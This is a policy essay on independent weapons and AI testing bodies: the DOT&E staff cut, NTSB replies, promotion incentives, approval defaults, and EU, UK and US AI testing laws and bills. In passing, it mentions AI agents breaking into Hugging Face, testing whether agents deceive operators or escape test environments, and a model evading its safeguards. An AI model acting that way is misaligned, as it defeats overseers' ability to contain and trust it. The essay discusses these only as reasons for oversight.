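Congress created the test director's office, usually called DOT&E, in 1983 after the Senate backed it 91 to 5, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The military services had been judging weapons they had spent years developing. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, says that troops received the M16 rifle without adequate testing and that it failed in combat.

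A new weapon first goes into *low-rate production*, which supplies enough copies for testing and prepares the factory. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires four steps before *full-rate production* can begin.

1. The director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many weapons the department must buy for the tests.
2. Testers try the weapon in the field. A computer simulation alone is not enough, and the manufacturer's staff can take part only in jobs they would also do in combat.
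3. The director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The Secretary of Defense and the defence committees in Congress receive the same report, word for word. Only then can the department decide on full-rate production.

The weapon's own budget pays for the tests, so a small office can insist on expensive ones.

The law requires a report, but the report does not have to be favourable. The Secretary can attach comments and approve a weapon that the director considers unfit, but the committees that fund it will have the same findings when he or she does so. In 2000 the director judged the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, effective but not suitable for operations. The Pentagon did not approve full-rate production until 2005, after a redesign and new tests. Two crashes in 2000 had killed 23 marines, so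 the report was probably only part of the reason for the delay.

The law also lets the department use a weapon before the report arrives. The department can send it to troops early, though the director must then report "as soon as practicable", or it can keep buying the weapon in small batches. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 F-35 fighters before the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

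### What the 2025 staff cut did

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop everything the law did not require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limited it to 30 civilians, including one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Contractors had to leave within seven days. Hegseth put the Navy's deputy for testing, Carroll Quade, in charge and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

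Counts of the earlier staff vary. GAO's headline figure is 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The order removed between 63% and 76% of the civilian workforce, depending on the starting figure. The table comes from the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), where the units add up to 89 positions before the order, not 126.

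| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some left the list because their tests had finished or the department had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. According to GAO's table, the office had about three programmes per civilian position before the order and almost six afterwards. With the January 2026 staffing, the ratio would be just under four if the list stayed the same length.

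Those averages don't show the office's loss of expertise. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they had to take on more weapons, including types they did not know well. The office also lost access to a contractor's test data for about two months and had less secure space for classified work. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the staff believed the changes also made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case.

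The loss of senior posts may matter as much as the total number lost. GAO, as quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, found that the office's senior civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. An admiral can more easily stall a mid-level analyst than a deputy director. The deputies had also kept the office running when administrations and directors changed.

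The department still needs the director's report before the programme can proceed, so understaffing should lead to late reports, thin reports or both. A late report holds up the programme, and the service will complain. A thin report satisfies the law as well as a thorough one, provided the director is willing to sign it. The cut therefore did more damage to the quality of the work behind the reports than to the legal requirement for them.

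The founding law already entitled the office's director to "sufficient professional staff", but the earlier text, in the U.S. Code's *10 USC 139*, gives no number and does not say who decides what is sufficient. Congress added to the law in December 2025, and the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* now also requires the Secretary to request a sufficient budget. Until 30 September 2027 the Secretary may not weaken seven named test activities, including the cyber assessment programme, unless the department sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. These activities have firmer protection than staff or budget because anyone can check whether they still exist.

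The office has recovered a little since its low point. It gained 15 positions, and Amy Henninger, a director confirmed by the Senate, took office on 23 March 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*. In June the office was still analysing how many people it needed.

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The argument has some basis, since many harmless facts can together reveal a secret. But the director must give Congress a version of the annual report that needs no special protection, and POGO points to another law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. In August, many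 of the files were still on the same website for anyone who knew their addresses, so removing the links did little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

Warren and Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, demanded that the Pentagon publish the reports again, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The committees can still read new reports, but voters and the press lose the easiest way to find out when the Secretary has approved a weapon against the director's advice.

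An approval power covers only what the law says needs approval. DOT&E's covers major acquisition programmes, which leaves out most of the *middle tier*, a faster purchasing route for prototypes and urgent equipment. In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more middle-tier projects, but by February 2026 only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list. Its staff told GAO that the military services could use this route to avoid tests. An opponent would therefore leave the approval power in place and move more purchases to the middle tier.

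### Findings that require an answer

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, has about 400 staff and cannot order anyone to change anything. It began work in 1967 with administrative ties to the new Transportation Department, which contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aircraft safety regulator.

The DC-10 cargo door failures show how little a safety recommendation could achieve when its recipient had no duty to respond. In June 1972 the rear cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario, and the pilots managed to land. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door, but the FAA let the manufacturer make them without a binding order. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its rear cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

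Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act that winter, and the board left the department in April 1975. The Transportation Secretary now has 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must give a timetable for anything the department agrees to do and reasons for anything it refuses. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply.

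The duty binds only the Secretary. Airlines, state governments and car makers can ignore the board, though they will have to explain that decision to journalists if there is another accident.

The board has long reported that recipients accept more than 80% of its recommendations. This is a high rate for a body without regulatory power, but the board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, and it may avoid recommendations that have no chance of being accepted. A new line in a manual also counts the same as a new braking system. The board first called for automatic train control after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

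Some refusals are reasonable. The board has asked for decades that children under two have their own seats on aircraft. The FAA replied that the extra fares would lead some families to drive instead, which is more dangerous. Because the FAA had to give this reason, others could check its estimate of how many families would switch.

The board's lack of regulatory power probably helped it stay independent. The FAA approves aircraft designs, so an FAA investigator who blamed a cargo door would also be criticising the colleagues who had approved it. The NTSB has no earlier approvals to defend. It also doesn't decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, the question on which industry lobbying is usually strongest. Companies can be more open with it because courts cannot admit its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The possible exception for investigative bodies in *Trump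 v. Slaughter* may add a legal advantage.

ICCVAM, the committee on alternatives to animal tests, also had a right to replies, but its recommendations led to less change. One difference is that more people follow a plane crash investigation, and remember who ignored a warning, than notice when a regulator turns down a new skin test. The influence of publication therefore depends on somebody outside government caring about the reply. An AI tester that reports obscure benchmark scores will have less influence than one that can describe a failure people recognise.

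An opponent can weaken this power by replying on time that it will study the matter, then taking years to do so. A president can leave seats on the board empty until it lacks a quorum, or dismiss members, as President Trump did with the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The most direct method is to stop publication, as White House officials reportedly did with the US AI testing centre in June 2026. A legal duty to publish would make that harder.

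### Promotion as a reason to cooperate

Before 1986, ambitious US officers avoided *joint posts*, which served several services at once, such as those on the staff of the Joint Chiefs. Each service promoted its own people, so a Navy captain on a joint staff spent two years away from the admirals who would decide his promotion. If he supported an Army plan over a Navy one, he might later face a promotion board of naval officers who remembered it. The services had little reason to send their best people, and the officers they sent had a strong incentive to defend their own service's position.

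The Goldwater-Nichols Act, which President Reagan signed on 1 October 1986, changed these incentives in two main ways. Officers generally had to complete a joint tour before becoming a general or admiral. The Act also set each service a target of promoting its officers on the Joint Staff at least as often as those at its own headquarters.

Suppose the Army promotes 15 of every 100 eligible colonels at its headquarters and has 20 eligible colonels on the Joint Staff. It then has to promote about three of those 20. If it sends its weakest colonels, it will have to make some of them generals, so it does better to send strong ones.

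Evaluations found that the rules partly worked. GAO reported in 2002 that more of the officers reaching the top ranks had joint experience than before. But in fiscal year 2001 the department still used waivers for one in four promotions to general or admiral, and it left more than a third of its most important joint posts without fully qualified joint specialists.

Many officers credited the Act with the services' good cooperation in the 1991 Gulf War. But the Act also strengthened the regional commanders who lead operations, so we cannot tell from the war how much the promotion rules contributed. To meet those rules, officers spend several years on a joint tour and the schooling that goes with it, time they could have spent commanding troops, ships or aircraft. Some officers took joint posts mainly to qualify for promotion and learned little. In 2016 Congress shortened the standard tour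 from three years to two.

The power of a promotion rule depends on the service being the only route to the top. A colonel cannot leave the Army, work elsewhere for ten years and come back as a general, but an AI engineer can leave government for a company that pays much more. A promotion rule would therefore affect career officials more than the technical staff whom a testing office most needs. It could still work for the managers who decide whether to use the office's results. For example, a law could require anyone who wants to run a ministry's technology department to spend two years at the central tester first.

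Opponents could weaken such a rule without repealing it by issuing waivers, shortening the tours or counting more jobs as joint. If a ministry could label its own liaison office a joint post, its officials would qualify without working for anyone else.

### When the deadline passes

Approval requirements cause more resentment than publication or promotion rules. Hegseth called speed of delivery the Pentagon's "organizing principle". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials acknowledged that a smaller test office could get weapons to troops faster, but warned of losing independent oversight. Anyone waiting for approval can see the delay, but nobody can point to the failures that the approval requirement prevented. Departments with urgent work therefore ask for exemptions, and each exemption strengthens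 the case for the next one.

Earlier testing can remove some of the delay. GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon policies for the main purchasing routes largely failed to involve testers early. A fault may take weeks to fix if testers find it in a prototype, but years if they find it after production starts.

A deadline can limit the rest of the delay, but the law must specify what happens if the coordinator misses it. The applicant can go ahead if approval is automatic, as in the proposed American AI Security Act, but must wait or apply again if refusal is automatic. DOT&E's gate has no deadline, so in practice a missing report works like a refusal.

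Suppose ministries submit 12 AI models a month to a testing office that can test 10. Then the office's opponents cut its staff, and it can test only 5.

| | Automatic approval | Automatic refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 2 models a month go into use untested | 2 models a month are held back |
| After the cut | 7 models a month go into use untested | 7 models a month are held back |
| Who notices the cut | Few people, until something fails | Every ministry that is waiting |
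| What an opponent gains from the cut | Less testing | Longer queues, and a stronger case for exemptions |

Automatic approval rewards anyone who underfunds the office, because every lost tester lets more models through. Automatic refusal gives the waiting ministries a reason to demand more testers, but also a reason to oppose the approval requirement itself. If they resubmit every refused model, the backlog grows by seven a month and passes 80 within a year, which few governments would tolerate for long.

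From 1938, a new drug application in the US took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly declaring its application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and under this rule Americans' protection from it depended on her persistence. In 1962 Congress changed the rule so that a company needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug.

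The better default depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that an untested model has a serious flaw, H the harm the flaw would cause and D the cost of holding back a sound model. Automatic refusal is better if

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If one model in 100 has such a flaw and each delay costs $2 million, refusal is worthwhile when the harm would exceed $198 million. A model that drafts replies to routine letters is unlikely to do that much damage, but one that controls a power grid could. A law could therefore apply automatic refusal to a short list of dangerous uses and automatic approval to everything else. Departments would then argue about whether a model's use is on the list, so the coordinator, not the applicant, should decide.

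A legislature can also avoid both defaults by sending overdue cases to a named minister, who must approve or refuse each one within a week and publish the reasons. Urgent military requests could follow the same route, but approval would expire after 90 days unless the coordinator had finished its test. The army would get its model quickly, and the minister would be on record as having approved it before testing was finished.

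## What current and proposed AI laws give the testing body

The EU's AI Act lets a public body demand access to a frontier model and order changes to it. Britain has no comparable law, and most of the US bills would give the American testing centre neither power. None of those bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

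Three American texts would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the committee's vote, contains the AI Security and Innovation Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is broader but exists only as a discussion draft. The third is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The table compares them with the two European bodies.

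| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commission decision; powers from the AI Act | Ministerial decision | Statute, ending after 5 years | Statute, ending after 3 years | Statute; no end date for the centre |
| Compelled access to models | Yes, including source code | None | None; voluntary agreements | For licensed private auditors, not the centre | None; voluntary information |
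| Gate before release | None | None | None | None | None |
| Publication | Must list models with systemic risk | As ministers allow | Director may publish evaluations | Must publish summaries of audit findings | May publish combined, anonymous data |
| Money | EU budget; no sum in the Act | Government budget; no legal minimum | $20 million a year authorised | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees | No sum named for the centre |
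| Protection of the director | None in the Act | None | None | None | No separate director named |
| Carve-outs | Military, defence and national security | None in law | None for defence | Risks from lawful federal activity | None in the section on the centre |
| Duty of others to respond | On companies | None | None | On companies | None |

The duties to respond listed in the table fall on companies. None of the texts requires a government department to wait for a test result or explain why it ignored one, although it was departments that took work from coordinators in the past. Neither House text requires the Senate to confirm the centre's director, a safeguard Congress could still add after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

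### The EU AI Office

The AI Act separates *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task, from the *AI systems* that companies build on them, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Only the European Commission, through its own AI Office, supervises the companies that provide the models. These companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

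The heaviest duties concern models with *systemic risk*, meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the Great American draft. Providers must test these models for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

If the Office suspects a problem, it and the Commission can take increasingly forceful steps.

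1. *Request documents.* A company that refuses, or supplies false information, risks a fine.
2. *Test the model.* The Office can do this if the documents do not show whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can bring in outside experts.
3. *Require changes.* The Commission can tell the company to obey the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
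4. *Impose a fine.* The maximum is 3% of the company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

A panel of independent scientists can also send the Office a formal alert about a model. This lets people outside the Commission put a danger on record, even if officials would prefer to leave the company alone.

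None of these steps has to come before release, so a developer can sell a new model in the EU without waiting for the Office. That avoids the queues that have turned departments against approval requirements elsewhere. It also means that no company would be delayed, and few outsiders would notice, if the Commission let the Office run short of testers.

The AI Board has much weaker powers. Each member state sends one representative. The AI Office attends without a vote and runs the Board's secretariat. The Board advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Office must consult the Board before testing a model but does not have to follow its opinion. On the ladder of powers, the Board can advise and convene. Its main value to the Office may be political, because governments that hear about a test in advance are less likely to oppose the result.

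National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the division of work between them and the Office changed in 2026. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which the Office would be the only supervisor of an AI system whose maker also makes the general-purpose model behind it. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council kept this idea in the deal they reached in May 2026 but listed exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in fields such as law enforcement, border control, the courts and finance. Authorities for products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, also still supervise the AI in those products.

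If a developer sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a bank builds a loan assistant on the same model, the Office supervises the model and the national bank supervisor checks the assistant. If the bank supervisor cannot finish an investigation without information about the model, the Act lets it ask the Office, which must send whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The Office's duty to respond as coordinator gives sector regulators a reason to use it instead of testing the model again.

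The Act does not cover AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" narrows this exemption. If an interior ministry uses one system both to analyse intelligence and to answer letters about passports, the Act applies because of the second use. But the supervisor may not know how the ministry uses the system. The Pentagon's computer exemption in the 1980s had the same problem.

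Changing the Office's powers requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and Council. That is harder than replacing an executive order, though the Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the Act within about two years. The more immediate danger is that the Commission, which decides whether to fine a developer, also promotes European AI companies and negotiates trade with the United States. If commissioners chose not to enforce the Act against a large American company, the Office could not overrule them.

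### Britain's institute without a statute

The UK AI Security Institute can't compel companies to do anything, yet leading developers give it their models to test. It grew out of a task force that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. Companies had practical reasons to keep their word, since the institute's staff find faults at no charge and a developer would rather hear about a fault before launch than after.

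Money made the offer attractive. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times the staff of the US centre and almost six times its funding. This is nearly twice as much funding per employee, which helps pay for computing time and for people whom AI companies also want to hire.

The institute also works closely with Britain's security agencies. It partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the communications intelligence agency GCHQ, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. The agencies can tell the institute how real attackers work, and the institute can offer them a civilian laboratory that companies are used to dealing with. This exchange may be one reason the agencies have not taken over the testing, although they could need the institute less as they build up their own AI teams.

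A new government could undo most of this without asking Parliament to repeal anything. Ministers could cut the institute's budget at the next spending review, narrow the subjects it covers by letter, stop it from publishing or merge it with another body. They have already changed its focus and its host department. GCHQ, by contrast, has a statutory basis in the Intelligence Services Act 1994. Ministers could move the testing of models for hacking skills there without a new law, and the institute would have no statutory task to cite in opposing the move.

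Other advantages would take longer to lose. Developers know the institute's methods, and journalists and members of Parliament can compare later claims with its published results. But skilled employees can leave within months if they expect a cut, and the methods are of little use without them.

One advantage of having no statute is that the institute could switch from testing for one danger to another without waiting for Parliament to amend a list of duties. This flexibility matters because testing methods quickly become outdated. A law could preserve it by guaranteeing the institute's existence, access to models and right to publish, while leaving the choice of tests to its director.

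### Six American proposals

The six main US proposals strengthen different bodies.

| Proposal | Body it mainly strengthens | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | NIST, with help from the Energy Department | Introduced 26 February 2026; sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Great American AI Act | The testing centre, under the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft released 4 June |
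| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | The testing centre, inside NIST | House Science Committee approved it 25 June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Introduced 23 July; sponsor reworking it in November |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST and outside testers | Principles published 7 October; no bill text |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Introduced 10 November; sent to two House committees |

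One of these proposals could become law quickly as part of the annual defence authorisation act, as the Pentagon's exemption from central computer buying once did. Congress had not finished the act for fiscal year 2027 by 1 December. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add limits on chip exports to the final version, but none of the six is among the bills they name.

The new Congress will have a Democratic majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That favours the proposals with the strictest duties for companies, but the president can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

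### Making the present centre permanent

The AI Security and Innovation Act would mostly write the centre's current work into law. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The centre would measure risks to national and economic security, and developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified tests. The director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

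One clause would go beyond codification by requiring any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies to include the centre's director, and by letting the director send findings directly to the National Security Council. Had this been law in June 2026, the centre could have claimed a place in the talks on Executive Order 14409's voluntary framework. But the officials involved would not have to respond to the findings, and a court probably would not help a director whom the president had left out.

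The centre would also have to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the AI systems it covers, written with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA. Under the executive order, the threshold for a covered model is classified. The bill does not repeal the order, so the government could end up with a public definition for the centre's tests, which outsiders could assess, and a classified one for the security review.

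The bill protects the centre's freedom to publish less than it seems to. The director "may" release an evaluation, so withholding one would not break any rule. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to suppress a report could ask the director not to publish it, then replace the director if they refused.

The rules protecting companies' information are firmer. The centre may not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government may use that information to regulate the developer. Companies would probably share more as a result. However, Obernolte has described the centre's evaluations as a toolbox for sector regulators, and his bill would stop those regulators from using part of it. A medical regulator could still use the centre's findings in its rules for hospitals. If it tried to act against the developer, the developer could argue that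 the findings came from a model it had supplied in confidence. The bill is unclear on whether the centre's own test results count as the developer's information.

The bill's $20 million a year covers fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. According to Transformer, House rules hold new bills to a ceiling from the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay each up to the vice president's salary. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

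An annual report to two committees would help Congress notice if the centre were losing staff or work. The report must cover the centre's budget, its consultations with other agencies and any staffing gaps. But the Commerce Secretary writes it, and a Secretary who had caused the gaps might understate them.

### The Senate version

The Future of AI Innovation Act has the longest history of the six. MeriTalk notes that a Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024. Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor the current version. It would make the centre a permanent part of NIST and give it 17 functions, from testing how well AI resists cyberattacks to finding ways to label synthetic images. All its standards would be voluntary.

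The bill lets only the company and the centre see a company's confidential material. The NSA or a sector regulator could not get a developer's files from the centre, which might make developers trust it more. The restriction could also do harm. If the centre found signs in those files that a model could help someone make a weapon, no clear exception in the section would let it pass the details to another agency. The director could share only combined information that does not identify the company.

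Under a separate programme, NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run *testbeds*, facilities for testing AI systems under controlled conditions. The programme could use classified facilities at the national laboratories to examine hacking skills and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The two agencies would have to evaluate it after three years, and it would end after seven. It would give NIST machines and security-cleared staff that it lacks, but the centre would depend on a partner that owns most of the equipment, as NAIRR already does.

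### Licensing private auditors

The Great American draft would give the centre far more authority, mainly over private auditors. It covers *large frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each would have to hire an *independent verification organisation* to check its safety work. The centre would license these auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of auditors that did poor work.

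Auditors could demand unredacted records, interviews and access to systems. The centre would not have the same access, but it could order an extra audit, for instance after a serious incident. It could also refer the auditors' findings to the Attorney General, who could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The draft sets out the duty to respond in more detail than any of the other US texts. Suppose an auditor learns on 1 March that a new version of a model can evade its safeguards, which contradicts the last audit.

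- By 8 March, the auditor must report this to the centre.
- By 15 March, the developer must tell the centre what it has done or will do, and attach the auditor's opinion on whether that is enough.
- By 29 March, the developer must describe to the auditor what it has actually done.

Transformer writes that the draft would not force companies to carry out their auditors' recommendations. That is true of the audit process itself, but the draft also requires the centre to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which a later director might read more broadly. Even without that broader reading, if a company did too little, there would be a signed statement from its own auditor saying so. The centre, the Attorney General and perhaps a court could read that statement after an accident.

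The centre's funding would also be better protected. Besides the $100 million a year authorised for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, the centre could charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without waiting for Congress. A hostile appropriations committee could still shrink the centre by withholding funds, but would find it harder to close it. A tester may come to favour the companies that pay it, but compulsory fees set by rule give companies less room to bargain than voluntary contracts do.

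However, the whole arrangement would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have a year before their first audit was due, so Congress would have only about two years of results when it had to decide. The draft also gives the centre 27 duties, one of which is to list occupations that need more training. A director who concentrated on dangerous models would leave many of these duties undone, and critics could cite each omission.

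The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so an auditor would not have to judge whether a model was safe for a military operation, even if the army were the developer's largest customer.

The draft's main political problem was its three-year override of state rules on developing AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the override a "generational mistake". States would get a poor exchange if Congress let the federal tester expire while the override stayed in force. The draft lowers that risk by ending both after three years, but states would still have lost three years in which to write their own rules.

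### The FRONTIER Act and its under secretary

Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, moved the draft's audit rules into the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would report critical safety incidents, and the federal and state attorneys general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

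The bill gives the regulatory work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, not to the testing centre. This official would license auditors, write the minimum rules for developers' safety plans, receive incident reports and adjust which companies the law covers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition that introduces the position, which adds only that the Secretary appoints the under secretary. Appointment by the Secretary is quick and avoids a stalled Senate confirmation, but the official would start without the public hearing and the senators' backing that a confirmed nominee has.

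This could weaken the centre even if nobody intended it. Developers would have to send reports to the under secretary but could still choose whether to give the centre a model. When their lawyers had time for only one office, developers would deal with the one that could have them fined. But the under secretary would need technical advice, and could make the centre important by asking it to test models after an incident.

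The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In November Trahan was reworking the bill and considering going ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes would demand more of companies but include no new powers for the testing centre.

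### A review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, is the only one of the six that would make a model's release conditional on a government review. MeriTalk reports that Commerce would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA. The NSA would then receive each covered model before release, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. A substantial change to a model would require a new review.

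These reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, so the NSA would take on the tests that Executive Order 14409 left to the centre. The centre could still offer voluntary tests for the same dangers, but developers that had just completed a compulsory review might see little point in them.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason to use a government tester, but it does not show that the tester must be the NSA, because the US centre already has agreements for classified tests.

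Since developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, the NSA would have to recruit enough reviewers for the busiest months.

### Cantwell's framework

In February, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which relied on voluntary standards. By October she wanted compulsory ones. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her six-point plan, under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards.

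Continuous testing would fit current practice, since developers often change a model after its release. It would also cost more than a single test and require lasting access to the model. The framework does not specify which part of government would do the testing. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

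The aide said that enforcement was undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties. The Democrats' victory puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee again, so her bill may have a better chance than most. Whether it strengthens the centre will depend on its wording, because standards from "NIST" could come from the centre or from one of the institute's other laboratories.

### Where the tester should sit

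The House committee's bill lets the Commerce Secretary study moving the centre out of NIST, but only to another part of Commerce, and it does not require a move. Transformer's sources say that some members of the Science Committee have also discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments.

The best reason to keep the centre at NIST is that NIST measures things and does not regulate. Companies already bring it problems that they would hide from an agency that could fine them, and engineers in many countries use its methods. Its scientists expect to publish their work, which makes it easier to notice when they publish nothing. But the centre's director ranks below the head of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, so warnings pass through several people before they reach the president.

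Placing the testing body directly under the Commerce Secretary, rather than in NIST, would give it a shorter route to decision-makers and bring it closer to the department's export controls, which the government used against Anthropic's models in June. The Great American draft does this. Licensing auditors is also easier to justify there than in NIST, whose reputation depends on not being a regulator. But Commerce exists to promote business, and a Secretary who has just announced a large AI investment may not welcome a report that the company involved has built a dangerous model.

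The Energy Department's laboratories have powerful computers, secure buildings and people who understand nuclear weapons, so they could run a dangerous test without sending the model to a contractor. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the department run a compulsory testing programme with daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. However, the department is also building an AI platform, the Genesis Mission, with help from AI companies. Its testers might have to criticise the department's partners, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to regulate the reactors it promoted.

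A security agency could do the testing. The NSA can compare a model's hacking skills with what foreign states already do, and it has far more cleared staff than the centre. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk, which is 134 times what the House committee's bill authorises for the centre. An agency of that size could absorb a sudden rise in testing. However, an agency that breaks into foreign networks may want to keep a newly found flaw secret so it can use it, while the companies at risk need to know about the flaw to repair it.

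Suppose a test shows that a model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls power stations. NIST would probably want to publish the test method for other developers to use. An office working alongside export-control officials would ask which foreign customers had access to the model. The Department of Energy could test the flaws on a copy of a real control system, and the NSA could check whether a hostile state was already exploiting them. All four responses could be useful, so a government that placed the tester in one agency would still need help from the others.

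Congress could therefore keep the centre in NIST and let it send particular tests to Department of Energy laboratories or the NSA, as the Senate bill partly does with its joint testbeds. The law would have to specify who decides that a test is needed and who may see the result. If a laboratory or the NSA could decline the work or withhold the result, the centre would depend on the agencies it was supposed to coordinate.
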